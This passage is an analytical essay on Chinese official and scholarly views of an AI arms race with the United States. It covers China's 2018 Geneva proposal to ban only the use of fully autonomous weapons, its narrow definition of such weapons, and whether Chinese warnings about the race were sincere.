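Some Chinese scholars also used the word "race". In July 2018 Tsinghua University published a report that put China "in a race of 'two giants' with the U.S." Xue Lan, who presented the report at the forum where Fu Ying spoke, later chaired the committee that wrote the national principles. According to the report, China led the world in AI papers, patents and venture capital, but had only 977 of the top AI researchers, against 5,518 in the United States. The report also found that more than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, so many of the papers counted toward China's lead were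 also evidence of cooperation.

In October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that China's goal was to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" using information technology and "intelligent technology". The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive of the arms company Norinco, predicted there that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that in future "there will be no people fighting" on the battlefield. He was at best partly right. By 2025 drones caused many of the casualties in Ukraine, but people still piloted most of them and soldiers still fought in trenches.

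Chinese military writers call this kind of war "intelligentized", a stage after "informatized" war, which depends on computer networks and precision weapons. According to the abstract of a 2021 article by Kania, reproduced in Erickson (2021), the Chinese military hoped to use the change to overtake the American military, not just match it. Allen heard the same hope in Beijing from a scholar at a Chinese think tank, who told him that the United States would probably spend too much on its existing ships and aircraft and too little on the new systems that could make them obsolete. China could meanwhile threaten aircraft carriers with cheap unmanned submarines.

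The Chinese government wrote in its July 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It blamed the United States for intensifying competition among major countries, and said that China's armed forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and risked being surprised by a rival's technology. The government therefore presented its build-up as a way of catching up, which was much the same argument American officials had used about China.

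Besides writing about intelligentized war, China was working on the technology for it. Early in 2018 the National University of Defense Technology set up two centres for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had more than 200 researchers between them, compared with about 700 staff at DeepMind. The Chinese company Ziyan sold the United Arab Emirates a small drone, the Blowfish A2, which it offered with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan claimed on its website that the drone could carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously.

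Advertisements are weak evidence of what a weapon can do. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found it hard to judge how sophisticated such weapons were. She thought they built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

### A ban on use, but not on development

China took its most specific position on military AI on 13 April 2018, when its delegation told a United Nations meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed China among the 26 states that supported a ban, the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

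However, the delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only" (Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Under such a ban, a country could develop and stockpile the weapons as long as it did not use them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

A ban on use alone has precedents. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas but not its production. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China had cited as a model in 2016, also left countries free to develop them. Many countries kept stocks of gas after 1925, yet armies hardly used it on European battlefields in the Second World War. Autonomous weapons would be harder to control in this way. Investigators can usually tell whether an army has used gas, but a supervised drone may differ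 from a fully autonomous one only in a software setting.

China's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon caused more doubt than its limiting the ban to use. China's position paper for the meeting listed five characteristics of such a weapon. The right-hand column gives examples of weapons that lack each characteristic.

| Characteristic in China's 2018 paper | What it would leave out |
|---|---|
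| Lethality | A drone that only jams radios |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | A weapon with a human supervisor who can correct it |
| No way to stop it once started | A weapon with an off switch |
| Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A weapon that can tell a tank from a bus |
| Learns autonomously and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A weapon with fixed software |

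On Kania's reading, a weapon that lacked even one of these characteristics could fall outside the definition. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not stop and that killed regardless of the target, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and said it would make a ban "both unnecessary and useless". In 2011 the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that can distinguish targets would not meet the definition Chinese diplomats used in Geneva.

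China also risked little by supporting a ban, because the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected one and members of the convention decide by consensus. Kania suggested that Beijing might be trying to pressure countries such as the United States, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion.

But she did not think the Chinese military was keen to let machines fight on their own. Its commanders were reluctant to give even their own soldiers much freedom, and the Communist Party insists on control. The Chinese company Tencent had recently taken a chatbot offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

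Chinese diplomats have defended the definition. An article in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reports that the Chinese delegates its researchers interviewed did not consider it narrow. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), China still used much the same characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones. "Unacceptable" is a more honest name for the category, because it makes clear that other autonomous weapons exist and that China does not want to ban them.

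### What Chinese scholars wrote about the race

Researchers at Tencent were discussing the dangers of racing before most of these official statements appeared. Ding described a 2017 Chinese-language book in which the company's research institute examined the Asilomar AI Principles in detail. Participants at a conference in California had agreed on these principles that January. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In the book, the institute called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Ding added that other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such calls.

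Feng Shuai, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, was more concerned about countries outside the contest. In a 2018 Chinese-language article on international relations in the age of AI, he expected the technology to widen the gap between countries that had it and those that did not. Kai-Fu Lee made a similar prediction that year.

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist then at Lancaster University in Britain, applied securitization theory to the Chinese government's domestic language about AI in a 2021 article in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*. He argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies, scholars and the public. Tension with other powers and old Chinese anxieties about technological backwardness made this easier. Critics of American race language make a very similar argument about Washington.

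Zeng also warned that treating AI as a security issue could undermine China's own goals. Allen found that the drone maker DJI, which many Americans saw as a Chinese success, developed all its flight software in California, and that American parts made up nearly 35 percent of the cost of materials in its products. Companies like this could lose a lot if governments start to treat foreign colleagues as a security risk.

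Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, surveyed what officials, officers and academics in China have written about military AI. They found an active debate that did not reject ethics as such. But Chinese writers tended to say that each state should set its own standards and that human control should mean control led by the Party. Such a writer could sincerely support "human control" of weapons but mean something different by it than a Western diplomat would.

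### Whether American words changed Chinese policy

There is no clear evidence that Chinese leaders changed a policy because Americans had called AI a race, though they almost certainly knew about the language. Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated American official and think-tank reports on AI and often cited them in their own reports.

According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the first steps towards an American AI strategy "appear to have heightened" Beijing's worries about falling behind. This claim concerns the effect of American policy rather than the effect of talk about a race.

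Chinese speakers cited American trade restrictions to explain why self-reliance was urgent. In April 2018 the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE soon came close to bankruptcy. Tan told legislators that the ban showed why China needed its own core technologies, and called it a "disaster" that the country must not repeat. Jack Ma said the same month that Americans controlled the market for chips, and asked his audience what would happen "if they stop selling".

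Even the ZTE ban mostly strengthened an existing policy. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan the Chinese government issued in May 2015, already aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Allen described self-reliance as an old goal that had "taken on new urgency". If a ban that nearly destroyed a large company mostly reinforced existing policy, speeches about a race probably had less effect. But the Politburo does not publish its discussions, so a larger effect may not appear in the public record.

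It is easier to show that officials in Washington used talk of Chinese AI to support their plans. Ding mentioned a leaked memo in which US National Security Council staff proposed centralising the country's 5G network, partly on the grounds that China was ahead in AI. They did not really explain how AI was relevant to the network.

### Sincere concern or cover for competition

Several points support the view that the Chinese warnings were a cover for competition. Allen considered the Geneva definition the strongest sign of insincerity. China was also selling armed drones to the Middle East while its officials warned about them. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the one ahead to slow down. Chinese researchers outside the government also put little pressure on it. Ding found that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the open letter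 against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. This last point is the weakest, because signing a foreign petition about weapons could be risky for a researcher in mainland China.

Several details suggest the warnings were sincere. Officials described specific ways a crisis could get out of hand, and they did so in private as well as in public. Arms makers also spoke openly. At an international conference in Beijing, one executive promised battlefields without people. It would have been odd for China to allow this if it had wanted its diplomacy to hide a military build-up. Allen pointed out that governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. A country in a security dilemma would do both, because it fears the race and also fears losing it.

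The speakers may also have disagreed with one another. Fu Ying was a career diplomat, General Ding worked for the military leadership, and Jack Ma ran a private company. One of the four myths Jeffrey Ding listed was that China's approach to AI was monolithic. Some of the apparent hypocrisy may therefore reflect ordinary differences between the foreign ministry and the military.

The fear of accidents was probably real. China had more to lose than most countries from an unintended war with the United States, and Chinese officials could want to avoid one without any goodwill towards Americans. The support for a ban looks much more like diplomacy, since a ban would not have required China to give up anything its armed forces wanted. Xi's offers to share data and technology fall somewhere in between, because Chinese companies would have gained from them, but foreign companies might have too.

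Chinese leaders continued to speak of both competition and cooperation. At the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi spoke of how China could "win superiority" in the field, according to a translation by CSET. Three months later, at the Shanghai conference where he had read out Xi's letter in 2018, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.
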